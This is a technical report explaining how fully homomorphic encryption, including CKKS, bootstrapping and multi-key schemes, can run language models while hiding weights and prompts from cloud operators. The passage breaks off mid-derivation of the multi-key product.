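# Computing on encrypted data to hide model weights and prompts from cloud operators

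## Who is hiding what from whom

Computing on encrypted data is a branch of cryptography that lets a machine calculate with numbers its operators cannot read. The two main families of methods are fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Both are much older than today's language models. Researchers now apply them to these models because the models mostly run on rented machines, whose operators can normally read everything on them.

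A cloud machine running a model holds two things worth hiding, the model's weights and the prompts people send it. The weights are billions of trained numbers that are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The example used throughout this report has three parties: a developer who owns the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, a hospital that wants to send it prompts containing patients' notes, and a cloud company that supplies the hardware. "Operator" means whoever controls the machine, whether that is the cloud company, its administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

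*SoK*, a survey of the field by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), counts 20 systems that have run language models of up to 8 billion parameters from end to end under CKKS, the FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on long vectors of numbers. The model in the example was deliberately chosen to be at the upper end of that range.

### What the operator can see

The hospital and the developer already use encryption. Disk encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive, and the hospital's connection to the cloud encrypts prompts in transit. Neither protects the weights or prompts while they are in use. Cloud systems usually encrypt data at rest and in transit but decrypt them for processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST. Running a model means multiplying inputs by weights, and an ordinary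 processor needs the unencrypted numbers to do that.

The prompt sits in memory as plain text, where the operating system can read it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). So can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and anyone with privileged access. The weights and every intermediate value sit in the same memory. Storage can hold more copies, in the decrypted model file, in logs, and in memory pages that the system has moved to disk.

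The operator can also learn things without reading any of the data. It carries the network traffic, so it sees who sends how much and when. It can estimate the length of an answer by timing the request, since longer answers take longer. It can also follow the access pattern, which is the sequence of memory addresses that a program touches. If a program looks up a word in a table, the row's address identifies the word even if the row's contents are unreadable.

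Encrypting the values does not by itself protect this second group. The AI company Cohere sells a service that runs models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that decrypts and processes data where the operator cannot access it. Cohere's *Security Model* still lists timing, sizes and the model's name among the things an observer may learn, and notes that the operator can stop the machine at any time.

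### What the machine computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 transformer layers of the same design. The values the model computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the prompt, whereas the weights are the same for every user.

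Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets a token use information from the tokens before it. Three weight matrices turn the token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query by the token's own key and the key of each earlier token to get a score for each, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It mixes the corresponding values in those proportions, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the token's vector. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and uses three more matrices. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

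Almost all of this is addition and multiplication. The exceptions are few:

- Softmax turns attention scores into proportions. For scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the i-th proportion is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exp(sⱼ).
- SiLU, inside the feed-forward network, maps a number x to x / (1 + exp(−x)).
- RMSNorm keeps the vectors at a steady size by dividing each one by the square root of the mean of its squared entries.

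These three operations take very little compute on an ordinary chip. CKKS natively supports only addition and multiplication, so much of the engineering goes into finding substitutes for the three.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the matrix products in its Llama-3-8B system by whose secrets they combine. Seven products multiply the developer's weights by data from the hospital's prompt. The other two, inside attention, multiply queries by keys and proportions by values, and both factors come from the prompt. A design that encrypts only the prompt can therefore leave the weights readable in the first seven products, but one that must also hide the weights from the machine has to encrypt both factors in all nine.

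To generate each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The software keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with the conversation, and because the model computes it from the prompt, it should have the same protection as the prompt.

### What it means to hide something

The weakest meaning of "hidden" is that the operator cannot recover the whole text. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, argued that this is too little and that a ciphertext should reveal no partial information either. They compared the encryption of their day to a handkerchief over the face, which still lets close friends recognise the wearer and strangers see the wearer's height and hair colour. A ciphertext that concealed a patient's name but revealed the diagnosis would be of no use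 to a hospital.

Cryptographers usually use a game to test whether an encryption scheme hides its messages. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, such as "test positive" and "test negative". A referee picks one by coin toss, encrypts it and gives the ciphertext to the adversary, who guesses which message it contains. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the scheme passes if no adversary with feasible computing power can beat one half by more than a negligible margin, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

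In a public-key scheme, the adversary also has the encryption key and can encrypt any message. Encryption must therefore use fresh randomness each time. Otherwise, the adversary could encrypt both candidate messages and see which result matched the ciphertext it was given.

Passing this game is equivalent to semantic security, which Goldreich defines in *Foundations of Cryptography* to mean that whatever anyone can efficiently compute from the ciphertext, they could also compute from the length of the message alone. An operator who already knows that the prompts come from a cancer ward can feasibly learn nothing more from the ciphertexts except something about the prompts' lengths, which encryption has to reveal. A proof of this guarantee normally assumes that some mathematical problem is hard.

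FHE extends the protection from the message to the whole computation. The operator produces every later ciphertext from the encrypted prompt and key material it already holds, so those ciphertexts give it no new information. Kun, an engineer who works on Google's compiler for FHE programs, writes in *Updates on HEIR Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computer never gets "even a single bit of information" about inputs, outputs or intermediate values.

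Semantic security is a property of an encryption scheme. When several parties exchange messages and some receive results, cryptographers need a broader definition, which they base on an imaginary, incorruptible referee. In the example, the developer gives the referee the weights and the hospital gives it the prompt. The referee runs the model and sends the answer to the hospital, and the developer and the operator receive nothing.

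A real protocol, which has no referee, counts as secure if a dishonest party can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary arrangement that has one. To prove this, one constructs a simulator, a procedure that is given only the dishonest party's input and output and imitates everything that party sees during the protocol. If no feasible test can tell the imitation from the real thing, the party has learned nothing beyond its own input and output.

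This definition does not cover what the output itself reveals. A hospital that collects enough answers learns something about the model, and the imaginary referee would not prevent that. The definition also does not cover dishonest input, so the developer could hand in a cheaper model than the one it advertised.

An honest-but-curious adversary follows the protocol but keeps everything it sees and tries to learn from it. A malicious adversary may do anything, including running different software or altering messages. An administrator reading memory dumps is honest-but-curious, while an intruder in control of the operating system may well be malicious. A machine's operator can usually write to its memory as well as read it, so "honest-but-curious" is an assumption about how the operator will behave, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept it.

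### Three arrangements

The definitions leave open who the adversary is, and published systems differ on this more than their similar titles suggest.

In the simplest arrangement, a single provider is both developer and operator, and only the prompt is secret. Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, uses this arrangement. The client turns the prompt into tokens, looks up their vectors, encrypts the vectors and keeps the secret key. The server keeps its weights unencrypted, computes on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted answer. The hospital could also keep its prompts private by running the model itself, but according to Kun, the provider regards the trained model as sensitive data, and shipping it to a customer's device risks exposing the weights to competitors. Kun has heard of cases where protecting the model matters more than protecting the user.

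In the second arrangement, the developer rents the machine, and both weights and prompts must stay secret from the operator. The developer and the hospital have a common adversary and may be willing to trust each other. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on trusted hardware by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, says a developer might want this arrangement to use a cloud provider without handing over the model, to place the model closer to its users, or to install it on a customer's own premises. In the last case the hospital is the operator, so only the weights need to be kept secret from the operator.

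In the third arrangement, the developer, hospital and operator don't trust one another, and each wants protection from the other two. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise require that the model owner and the data owner can each keep their information secret without having to trust each other or the operator.

*STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) also describes a system with a developer, a cloud server and a data owner. It protects the data by secretly reordering them, adds trusted hardware to protect the weights, and presents this as a faster alternative to FHE and MPC. Its description of the parties also applies to encrypted computation, but its security results do not.

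| Arrangement | Prompt is secret from | Weights are secret from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider owns model and machine | the provider | the hospital, in so far as they stay on the provider's machine |
| Developer rents the machine | the operator | the operator |
| All three distrust one another | the operator and the developer | the operator and the hospital |

With three parties, security also depends on which of them might collude. An operator that opens a customer account sees both everything visible on the machine and the answers, so a security proof that treats the operator and customer as separate adversaries does not cover this case.

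### Four questions for any design

The main questions about a system that computes on encrypted data are whether the prompt is hidden, whether the weights are hidden, whether the answer is correct, and what else leaks. The first two have a definite meaning only if they name the party from whom the prompt or weights are hidden. The third is easy to forget, but it needs a separate answer because an operator that cannot read a prompt may still be able to run the wrong model on it.

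Themis, by Fan and colleagues, hides the prompt from the server, assuming that the mathematical problem behind CKKS is hard. It does not protect the weights, which its security analysis treats as public. The analysis covers only an honest-but-curious server, so correctness depends on the server following the protocol. The analysis also treats the prompt's length and the running time as public, and it excludes access patterns and side channels (information that escapes through timing, addresses or power use).

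Cohere's service depends on trusting the hardware, so the answers for it are different. Cohere counts a malicious operating system among the threats it defends against, and the customer's software checks which program is running before it sends any data. The two designs are more alike on the fourth question than this difference suggests, because in both the operator can still tell roughly how much text the hospital sent and how long the machine worked on it.

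## Running a model on an encrypted prompt

In the simplest arrangement, the provider can use FHE to run its whole model on the hospital's encrypted prompt. Researchers proposed the idea about thirty years before the first scheme achieved it.

### From 1978 to 2009

*On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) uses the example of a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented time-sharing computer and doesn't trust the systems programmers there. If the company encrypts its records, the computer can store them but can't work out the size of the average loan. The paper proposes looking for "privacy homomorphisms", encryption functions that let the computer operate on ciphertexts and get the right result in encrypted form.

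RSA encryption already lets you multiply encrypted numbers. It turns a message x into xᵉ modulo a large number n. Since xᵉ · yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product. But RSA offers no way to add, and it uses no randomness, so anyone can see when two ciphertexts hold the same number. The paper's other examples had weaknesses too, and Rivest said in the printed discussion that he found none of them very satisfactory. Brickell and Yacobi, in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, later broke four of the proposals, two of them using only ciphertexts.

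The 1978 paper also showed that if a computer can encrypt constants of its choice and see the results of comparisons, it can find any encrypted number by binary search. This ruled out one of the loan company's own questions, how many loans exceeded $5,000. Modern schemes avoid the problem by keeping the results of comparisons encrypted too.

Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009) described the first scheme that could compute any function on encrypted data. A scheme can do this if it can add and multiply encrypted bits without limit, because x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and any program can be built from these gates. The difficulty was that ciphertexts need some noise to be secure, and every operation added more, until they no longer decrypted correctly.

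### A toy scheme

Let the hospital's secret key be the pair (3, 5), and do all arithmetic modulo 97, so that numbers wrap round to 0 at 97. To encrypt a message m between 0 and 3, the hospital picks two random numbers a₁ and a₂ and a small random noise e, and computes

b = 3a₁ + 5a₂ + 24m + e (mod 97).

The ciphertext is ((a₁, a₂), b). Multiplying by 24 spreads the four messages out to 0, 24, 48 and 72, which leaves room for noise between them. To decrypt, the hospital subtracts 3a₁ + 5a₂ from b and rounds to the nearest multiple of 24.

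| | (a₁, a₂) | 3a₁ + 5a₂ mod 97 | 24m | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | (10, 20) | 33 | 24 | 2 | 59 |
| Message 2 | (7, 30) | 74 | 48 | 1 | 26 |
| Sum | (17, 50) | 10 | 72 | 3 | 85 |

The server receives only the columns for (a₁, a₂) and b. It adds the two ciphertexts entry by entry and gets ((17, 50), 85). The hospital computes 85 − 10 = 75 and rounds to the nearest multiple of 24, which is 72, or 3 × 24, so the decrypted sum is 3. The server has added 1 and 2 without access to either number or the result.

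The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. Three times the first ciphertext is ((30, 60), 80), which decrypts to 78 and rounds to 3. A model mostly computes sums of activations multiplied by weights, so these two operations cover much of its computation when the server knows the weights.

The noise grows during the computation. Adding the two ciphertexts gave noise of 2 + 1 = 3, and tripling the first one gave 6. Rounding works as long as the total noise stays below 12, half the spacing between messages. With noise of 13, the sum would decrypt to 85, which is closer to 96 than to 72, so the hospital would read 4 instead of 3. Adding seven encryptions of 0, each with noise 2, would give 14, which rounds to 1 instead of 0.

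Without the noise, though, the encryption would not be secure. Someone who knew both messages could subtract 24m from each b and solve the resulting two equations in two unknowns to get the key, (3, 5). With the noise, the same calculation gives (76, 85), which is far from the key.

Finding the key from many such approximate equations is the learning with errors (LWE) problem. Regev explains in *The Learning with Errors Problem* that Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve linear equations, combines the equations and so amplifies the errors until the results contain essentially no information. The toy key is still easy to find by trying all 97² = 9,409 possibilities. Real keys have thousands of entries or more, and the best algorithms Regev knew of took time exponential in the number of entries.

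The encryption is secure if nobody can tell values of 3a₁ + 5a₂ + e from uniformly random numbers, given a₁ and a₂. In that case, b looks like the message plus a uniformly random number modulo 97, and such a sum reveals nothing about the message. Regev describes a proof that anyone who could tell the two apart could also find the key.

### From lists to polynomials

The toy scheme uses three numbers to encrypt one. With a key of n entries it would use n + 1, and the public keys of such schemes tend to grow with n². Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev introduced a version called ring-LWE in *On Ideal Lattices and Learning with Errors Over Rings* to remove this overhead.

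Ring-LWE treats a list of N numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and multiplies polynomials under the rule that xᴺ = −1. With N = 4, multiplying 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ by x gives −4 + x + 2x² + 3x³. The coefficients have moved along one place, and the last has come round to the front with its sign changed. A single random polynomial a therefore does the work of N random lists, all of them shifted copies of one another. The ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

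b = a·s + m + e,

where the secret s, the message m and the noise e are now polynomials as well. It uses 2N numbers to carry the N coefficients of m. The shifted copies add structure that an attacker might exploit, although Regev knew of no way to do so.

### How CKKS calculates

The toy scheme works with whole numbers and removes the noise by rounding, but a language model works with fractions and tolerates small errors. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, by Cheon, Kim and colleagues, introduced CKKS, a scheme for this kind of approximate arithmetic. CKKS treats the encryption noise as one more rounding error and leaves it in the result.

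Suppose the hospital wants to multiply 1.5 by 2.25. It multiplies both by a scale of 10,000, giving 15,000 and 22,500. Encryption adds noise, giving perhaps 15,003 and 22,498. Their product is 337,537,494, which has a scale of 10,000², or 100 million. If the server kept squaring the result, the scale would grow to 10¹⁶ and then 10³², and the modulus, which has to be larger than the numbers, would double in length each time.

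CKKS therefore follows each multiplication with a step called rescaling. The server divides the ciphertext by 10,000 and rounds, which leaves 33,754, or 3.3754 at the original scale. The exact answer is 3.375. Rescaling also divides the modulus by 10,000, so each multiplication removes four digits from the modulus. A modulus that starts at 10²⁰ would be too small to hold another product after three multiplications in a row.

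A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications it can still undergo. Additions don't use up levels, and multiplications done in parallel use no more levels than a single one, so the number of levels a computation needs depends on its longest chain of dependent multiplications. In the system that Fan and colleagues built for Llama-3-8B, a fresh ciphertext has 37 levels, each taking up 59 bits of the modulus.

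Cheon and colleagues showed that a calculation done this way loses at most one more bit of precision than the same calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Approximations elsewhere in a program can increase the loss. When Kun ran a small fraud-detection network under encryption, the total loss was about two bits.

#### Packing numbers into slots

A ciphertext with N coefficients holds N/2 numbers, in positions called slots. The hospital picks a message polynomial whose values at N/2 fixed points are the numbers it wants to encrypt, multiplied by the scale. If one polynomial has the value 5 at some point and another has the value 3 there, their sum has the value 8 and their product has the value 15. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts therefore adds or multiplies the numbers in every pair of matching slots at once. The fixed points are complex numbers that satisfy xᴺ = −1, so replacing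 xᴺ with −1 in a polynomial doesn't change its values at those points.

With N = 65,536, a common choice, there are 32,768 slots. That is enough for eight of Llama-3-8B's 4,096-entry token vectors.

Since addition and multiplication only combine numbers in the same slot, CKKS also needs rotation, which shifts all the numbers by a fixed number of slots. The server can use rotation to add up the entries of a vector. Starting from (1, 2, 3, 4), it shifts by one to get (2, 3, 4, 1) and adds the two vectors, which gives (3, 5, 7, 5). It then shifts this result by two and adds again, and every slot holds 10. Each step doubles the number of entries in the sum, so 4,096 entries take 12 rotations.

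#### Multiplying two ciphertexts

Decrypting a ciphertext means computing b − a·s, so the product of two messages is approximately

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The server can compute b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ from what it has. But the result has three parts, and decrypting it takes s² as well as s. A key switch reduces it to two parts that can be decrypted with s alone. *TUTTI* (2026), a paper on faster bootstrapping, defines a key switch as turning an encryption under one secret into an encryption of the same message under another. For the switch, the hospital gives the server an evaluation key, which contains s² encrypted under s. Rotation also changes the secret, so it needs its own evaluation keys.

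| Operation | Effect on the slots | Levels used | Evaluation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | adds matching slots | none | no |
| Multiplication by known numbers | multiplies matching slots | one | no |
| Multiplication of two ciphertexts | multiplies matching slots | one | yes |
| Rotation | shifts all slots by a fixed amount | none | yes |

### Bootstrapping

A language model needs far more than 37 multiplications in a row. The hospital could decrypt the values and encrypt them afresh each time the levels ran out, but then it would have to stay online and take part in the computation. Gentry's solution lets the server run the decryption procedure itself, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is a computation that takes a ciphertext and a key as inputs, so the server can run it with the key encrypted. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message, with room for further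 operations.

Gentry's more accessible account, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so a worker puts the box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key, uses the second box's gloves to unlock the first, and carries on. This works only if unlocking takes less than a minute. Similarly, an encryption scheme has to be able to evaluate its own decryption with at least one operation to spare.

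The CKKS version has four steps, which *TETRIS* (2024), a paper on searching large encrypted datasets, lists as follows:

1. Raise the modulus. The server treats the numbers in the ciphertext as numbers modulo something much larger. According to *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), this takes no actual computation, but it changes what the ciphertext decrypts to. In the toy example, the sum ((17, 50), 85) decrypts to 85 − 301 = −216 if nothing wraps round at 97. This is 75 − 3 × 97, the right value plus an unwanted multiple of the old modulus.
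2. Move the coefficients into the slots. The unwanted multiples are in the polynomial's coefficients, and the server can only apply a function to numbers in slots.
3. Remove the multiples. The server has to reduce each number modulo the old modulus, and the graph of that function is a sawtooth, which no polynomial matches exactly. The message is small compared with the old modulus, however, so the server can use a polynomial that follows the sawtooth closely near the multiples and ignore the rest.
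4. Move the results back to the coefficients.

A variant in *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) replaces the third step with another function that the program has to compute anyway, so one bootstrap both refreshes the ciphertext and computes that function.

Bootstrapping removes noise in Gentry's original scheme, but in CKKS the noise is part of the value, so bootstrapping adds a little more error. It restores the capacity for further multiplications, measured in levels, but uses some of those levels itself. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) gives the number of levels left afterwards as the full number minus those used by the two conversions and the modular reduction.

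*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses N = 65,536 and has 13 levels left after each bootstrap. A larger modulus needs a larger N to be equally secure, and at half this N, the paper's security target would leave no usable levels. Each bootstrap takes roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication, so designers work hard to reduce the number of bootstraps.

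### One transformer layer

In Fan and colleagues' system, the ciphertexts that enter a layer hold one vector for each token of the prompt. The layer first normalises each vector with RMSNorm. To do this, the server squares every slot, sums the squares using rotations, approximates one over the square root of their mean, and multiplies the vector by the result.

The server next computes the queries, keys and values by multiplying each encrypted vector by three unencrypted weight matrices. Since a ciphertext can only multiply matching slots, the server works through each matrix one diagonal at a time. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vector is (5, 6), the main diagonal is (1, 4), and multiplying it by the vector gives (5, 24). The other diagonal, taken from the top right, is (2, 3), and multiplying it by the rotated vector (6, 5) gives (12, 15). The sum is the correct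 product, (17, 39). The diagonal multiplications don't depend on each other, so the whole matrix product uses one level.

Attention multiplies queries by keys, then proportions by values. Both sides of each product are ciphertexts, so each multiplication needs an evaluation key. Between the two products, the server applies an approximation of softmax. The fourth weight matrix is unencrypted, and the server applies it the same way as the first three.

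The feed-forward network begins with another normalisation. Two weight matrices each expand the vector to 14,336 entries. The server applies an approximation of SiLU to one expanded vector and multiplies the result by the other, slot by slot. A third weight matrix brings the product back to 4,096 entries, and the server adds this to the vector. Fan and colleagues then bootstrap the ciphertexts so that the next layer starts with enough levels. They also bootstrap inside the layer, for example during softmax.

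The arrangement of numbers in the slots matters a great deal, because rearranging them uses rotations and sometimes levels. A layout that suits a whole prompt can waste slots when the model generates one token at a time, since a vector of 4,096 entries fills only an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the remaining slots with interleaved copies of the vector, so that one multiplication covers several diagonals.

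The KV cache also works under encryption. Kanpak and Unat store it as ciphertexts at exactly the levels attention needs, and their server can reuse these ciphertexts without bootstrapping them again.

### Replacing softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm

An approximating polynomial only has to be accurate over the range of inputs it will receive. Fan and colleagues run the unencrypted model on sample text, record the smallest and largest inputs to each function in each layer, and widen these limits by a factor of 1.2. They then look for the lowest-degree polynomial whose error stays below a chosen tolerance throughout the widened range.

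A wider interval needs a higher degree. SiLU is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, and it bends from one to the other around zero. Between −4 and 4 this is a gentle curve. Between −400 and 400 it looks like a sharp corner with a straight line on each side, and a polynomial of low degree can't turn that sharply and then run straight. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound for this, according to which an error below τ is achievable with any degree d that satisfies

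d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/r).

Here h is half the width of the interval, and C and r depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the width doubles the sufficient degree. For very smooth functions a lower degree can be enough, but it still depends on the width.

Higher-degree polynomials use more levels, but the number of levels grows more slowly than the degree. The server can compute x², square it to get x⁴, square that to get x⁸, and so on, so a degree of 64 takes about six multiplications in a row. Fan and colleagues' figures for SiLU fit this pattern. With a tolerance of 2⁻¹², about 0.0002, the polynomials had an average degree of 64 and used about 6.2 levels per layer. Relaxing the tolerance to about 0.02 reduced the average degree to 23 and the levels to about 4.8.

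The server can't give large values special treatment because it doesn't know where they are. It applies the same polynomial to every slot, so one unusually large activation widens the interval for all of them. Language models do produce such outliers, and Fan and colleagues use two existing methods to shrink them:

- Some special tokens at the start of a text produce very large activations. The server puts a fixed, public prefix in front of every prompt and computes its keys and values in advance, without encryption. This keeps the activations of the tokens after it in a steadier range.
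- A few positions in the vectors are consistently large. Multiplying the vectors by a suitable matrix spreads these values out, turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), for example. The developer can build this matrix and its inverse into the weights beforehand, so it adds no encrypted operations.

Softmax is harder because it involves exponentials and a division. Ordinary software first subtracts the largest score from all the others. Finding the largest would take comparisons, so Fan and colleagues instead subtract a constant estimated from sample text. This gives the same proportions because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. They then divide the scores by 2ᵏ to fit them into a narrow interval, approximate the exponential with a polynomial, and undo the division in k rounds. Each round squares the proportions and divides them by the sum of the squares, which has the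 same effect as doubling the scores. For example, proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52 in one round, or about 0.69 and 0.31.

Most of the middle layers need two rounds, which cover scores spread over a range of about 19 for a 128-token prompt. The last layer needs five rounds, which cover a range of about 155, and the extra rounds require extra bootstraps.

These approximations seem to do little harm to the model. Fan and colleagues replaced the original functions with polynomials and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 1,016 tokens. It rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They ran that test without encryption, so it doesn't include the noise that CKKS adds. For the encrypted model, they report only that three runs on one 128-token input all gave the expected next token.

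Kanpak and Unat found a case where the noise did change the output. They compared encrypted and ordinary runs of a very small model on 13 prompts of 40 to 52 tokens. The generated tokens matched for every prompt except the 48-token one. The mismatch came from a division inside softmax, where the number to be inverted had become so small that the error from one bootstrap far exceeded it. The model had random weights, so the result is little evidence of how often this would happen in a trained model.

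### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the server holds an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary. It can send these scores to the hospital, which decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts the token's vector and sends it back. This requires the hospital to stay online until the answer is complete.

Kanpak and Unat keep this step on the server. Their program computes an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the highest-scoring token and 0 everywhere else, then multiplies this list by the model's table of token vectors. This multiplies every row except the chosen token's by approximately 0, so adding the rows gives that token's vector, still encrypted.

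Reading a single row would be much quicker, but the row's address would reveal the token. More generally, Gentry notes that a server skipping part of its encrypted input would learn that this part was irrelevant. The server also can't stop when the answer is finished, because it can't see the token that marks the end, so the hospital has to fix the number of tokens in advance.

### What the server learns

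The server learns nothing, in the sense of semantic security, about the prompt, any intermediate value or the answer, as long as the cryptographic assumption holds and the server has no decryption key.

Kanpak and Unat prove this for their system by comparing everything the server sees (the public parameters, the evaluation keys, the encrypted prompt and every ciphertext it computes) with what it would see if the hospital had encrypted only zeros. They move from the first case to the second by replacing the prompt's ciphertexts with encryptions of zero, one at a time. If a feasible test could tell the two cases apart, it would have to detect at least one of these replacements, and it could then be used to win the guessing game that defines secure encryption.

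The assumption has two parts. The first is that ring-LWE is hard for the chosen N and modulus. The second, called circular security, is that the hospital can safely publish its secret key encrypted under itself, which is in effect what the evaluation keys contain. Gentry notes that no attack on circular security is known for most schemes, including his own, but that it is usually hard to prove.

The hospital must also avoid sharing the decrypted results with the server. A decrypted CKKS result still contains the encryption noise, and a known attack recovers the secret key from such results. Kanpak and Unat's client sends no decrypted results back, so the attack doesn't apply to their system.

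The proof treats the prompt's length, the number of tokens to generate and the design of the model as public.

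## Hiding the weights as well

Most systems that run language models under FHE encrypt the prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server. These include Themis by Fan and colleagues, Kanpak and Unat's system, and *Cerium* (2025), which spreads encrypted inference over several graphics processors. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) treats unencrypted weights as the normal case for private language models.

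Encrypting only the prompts suits a provider that owns its machines, because it needs to hide the weights only from its customers, who never receive them. If a developer rents its machines, anyone who can read the server's memory can copy the whole model, however well the prompts are encrypted.

According to *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), the choice between plain and encrypted weights depends on whether the model's owner is willing to share them with the server. The paper's method works either way, and encrypting the weights affects only the running time.

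### Why encrypted weights cost more

If the weights were encrypted, seven of the nine matrix products in each layer of Themis would multiply one ciphertext by another instead of by known numbers.

To multiply a ciphertext (a, b) by known numbers, the server multiplies a and b separately, and the result is still a pair. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes four polynomial products and produces a three-part result, which then needs a key switch.

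The key switch takes most of the time. *EncFormer* (2026), a paper on combining FHE with MPC, reports timings on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor with N = 65,536. Multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers took 0.36 milliseconds, multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.65, and a rotation, which is mostly a key switch, took 2.32. In a second, slower software library, the two multiplications took about 14 and 49 milliseconds.

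A matrix product doesn't need a key switch for every multiplication, since the server can add up the three-part results and switch only the sum. Bae and colleagues avoid most of the remaining overhead by treating an encrypted matrix M as two ordinary matrices A and B, such that

M ≈ B − S·A,

where S is a matrix made from the secret key. Multiplying both sides by a known weight matrix U gives MU ≈ BU − S·(AU). The server can therefore compute BU and AU with ordinary, highly optimised software, and the two results together are an encryption of MU. Preparing U in advance reduces the work to one ordinary product. If U is encrypted too, the server needs four ordinary products for very large matrices and eight in the general case. By this count, encrypting the weights makes each matrix product two to eight times as much work.

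The gap looks wider in *MOAI* (2026), which runs BERT, a small language model, on encrypted text. On an ordinary processor, its products of two ciphertexts take 40.3 seconds, while its attention products with known weights take 37.4 seconds for 18 times as many multiplications. The comparison is rough because the matrices differ in shape and layout.

Encrypted weights also take up much more memory. By *EncFormer*'s formula for ciphertext size, each number packed into a slot takes 32 bytes for every 8-byte piece of the modulus. Even with two such pieces, enough for a single multiplication, 8 billion weights would take up about 512 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes unencrypted at the usual two bytes each.

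### One key

One key is enough if the developer and the user are the same organisation, such as a hospital that has trained its own model and rents only the machine. The hospital encrypts the weights once and uploads them. It then encrypts each prompt under the same key and decrypts each answer. It can be offline while the server computes the answer.

In *fhe-llm-demo*, a small open-source project, the client encrypts both the question and the weights of a toy question-answering model. The model has one feed-forward block, vectors of 16 entries and a vocabulary of 65 tokens, and it has memorised the answers to 20 questions. In one run the server took 50 seconds to answer "what do cows drink" with "milk". It computed all four positions of the answer in one pass, whereas a normal language model has to generate one token at a time.

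When the developer and the hospital are separate organisations, a single key lets whichever one holds it read the other's data. A hospital with the key can decrypt the model as soon as it gets a copy of the encrypted weights from the operator, and a developer with the key can read the hospital's prompts and answers. A single key is acceptable only when the two trust each other and want protection from the operator alone.

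*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single key in a different way. The developer encrypts the weights under its own key and sends them to the hospital, which runs the model on its own machine. The prompt never leaves the hospital, so it needs no encryption. Multiplying encrypted weights by data the hospital knows takes relatively little computation. But the results are encrypted, so if the next layer's weights are encrypted as well, that layer has to multiply two ciphertexts, which takes more.

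Ren and colleagues encrypt only the parts of an image-recognition model that matter most to its accuracy. The hospital multiplies the encrypted results by random values and sends them to the developer, who decrypts them and sends them back. The hospital then removes the random values and finishes the computation without encryption. This cuts time and memory by up to 97%, but the developer has to be online for every batch of images. It also protects the weights less than encrypting everything would, because the hospital can read most of them and the protection depends on the model working badly without the encrypted ones. Ren and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol.

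### Separate keys and shared keys

When the developer and hospital don't trust each other, they can use multi-key FHE, which computes on data encrypted under different keys. The developer encrypts the weights under its own key, and the hospital encrypts the prompt under its own. The server combines the two ciphertexts, and decrypting the result requires both secret keys. López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan introduced the idea in 2012, and *On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2014) is a later version of their paper.

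To see what this adds to the cost, suppose the developer's key is s and the hospital's is t. The product of an encrypted weight and an encrypted activation is approximately

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂t) = b₁b₂ − a₁b₂s − a₂b₁t + a₁a₂st.

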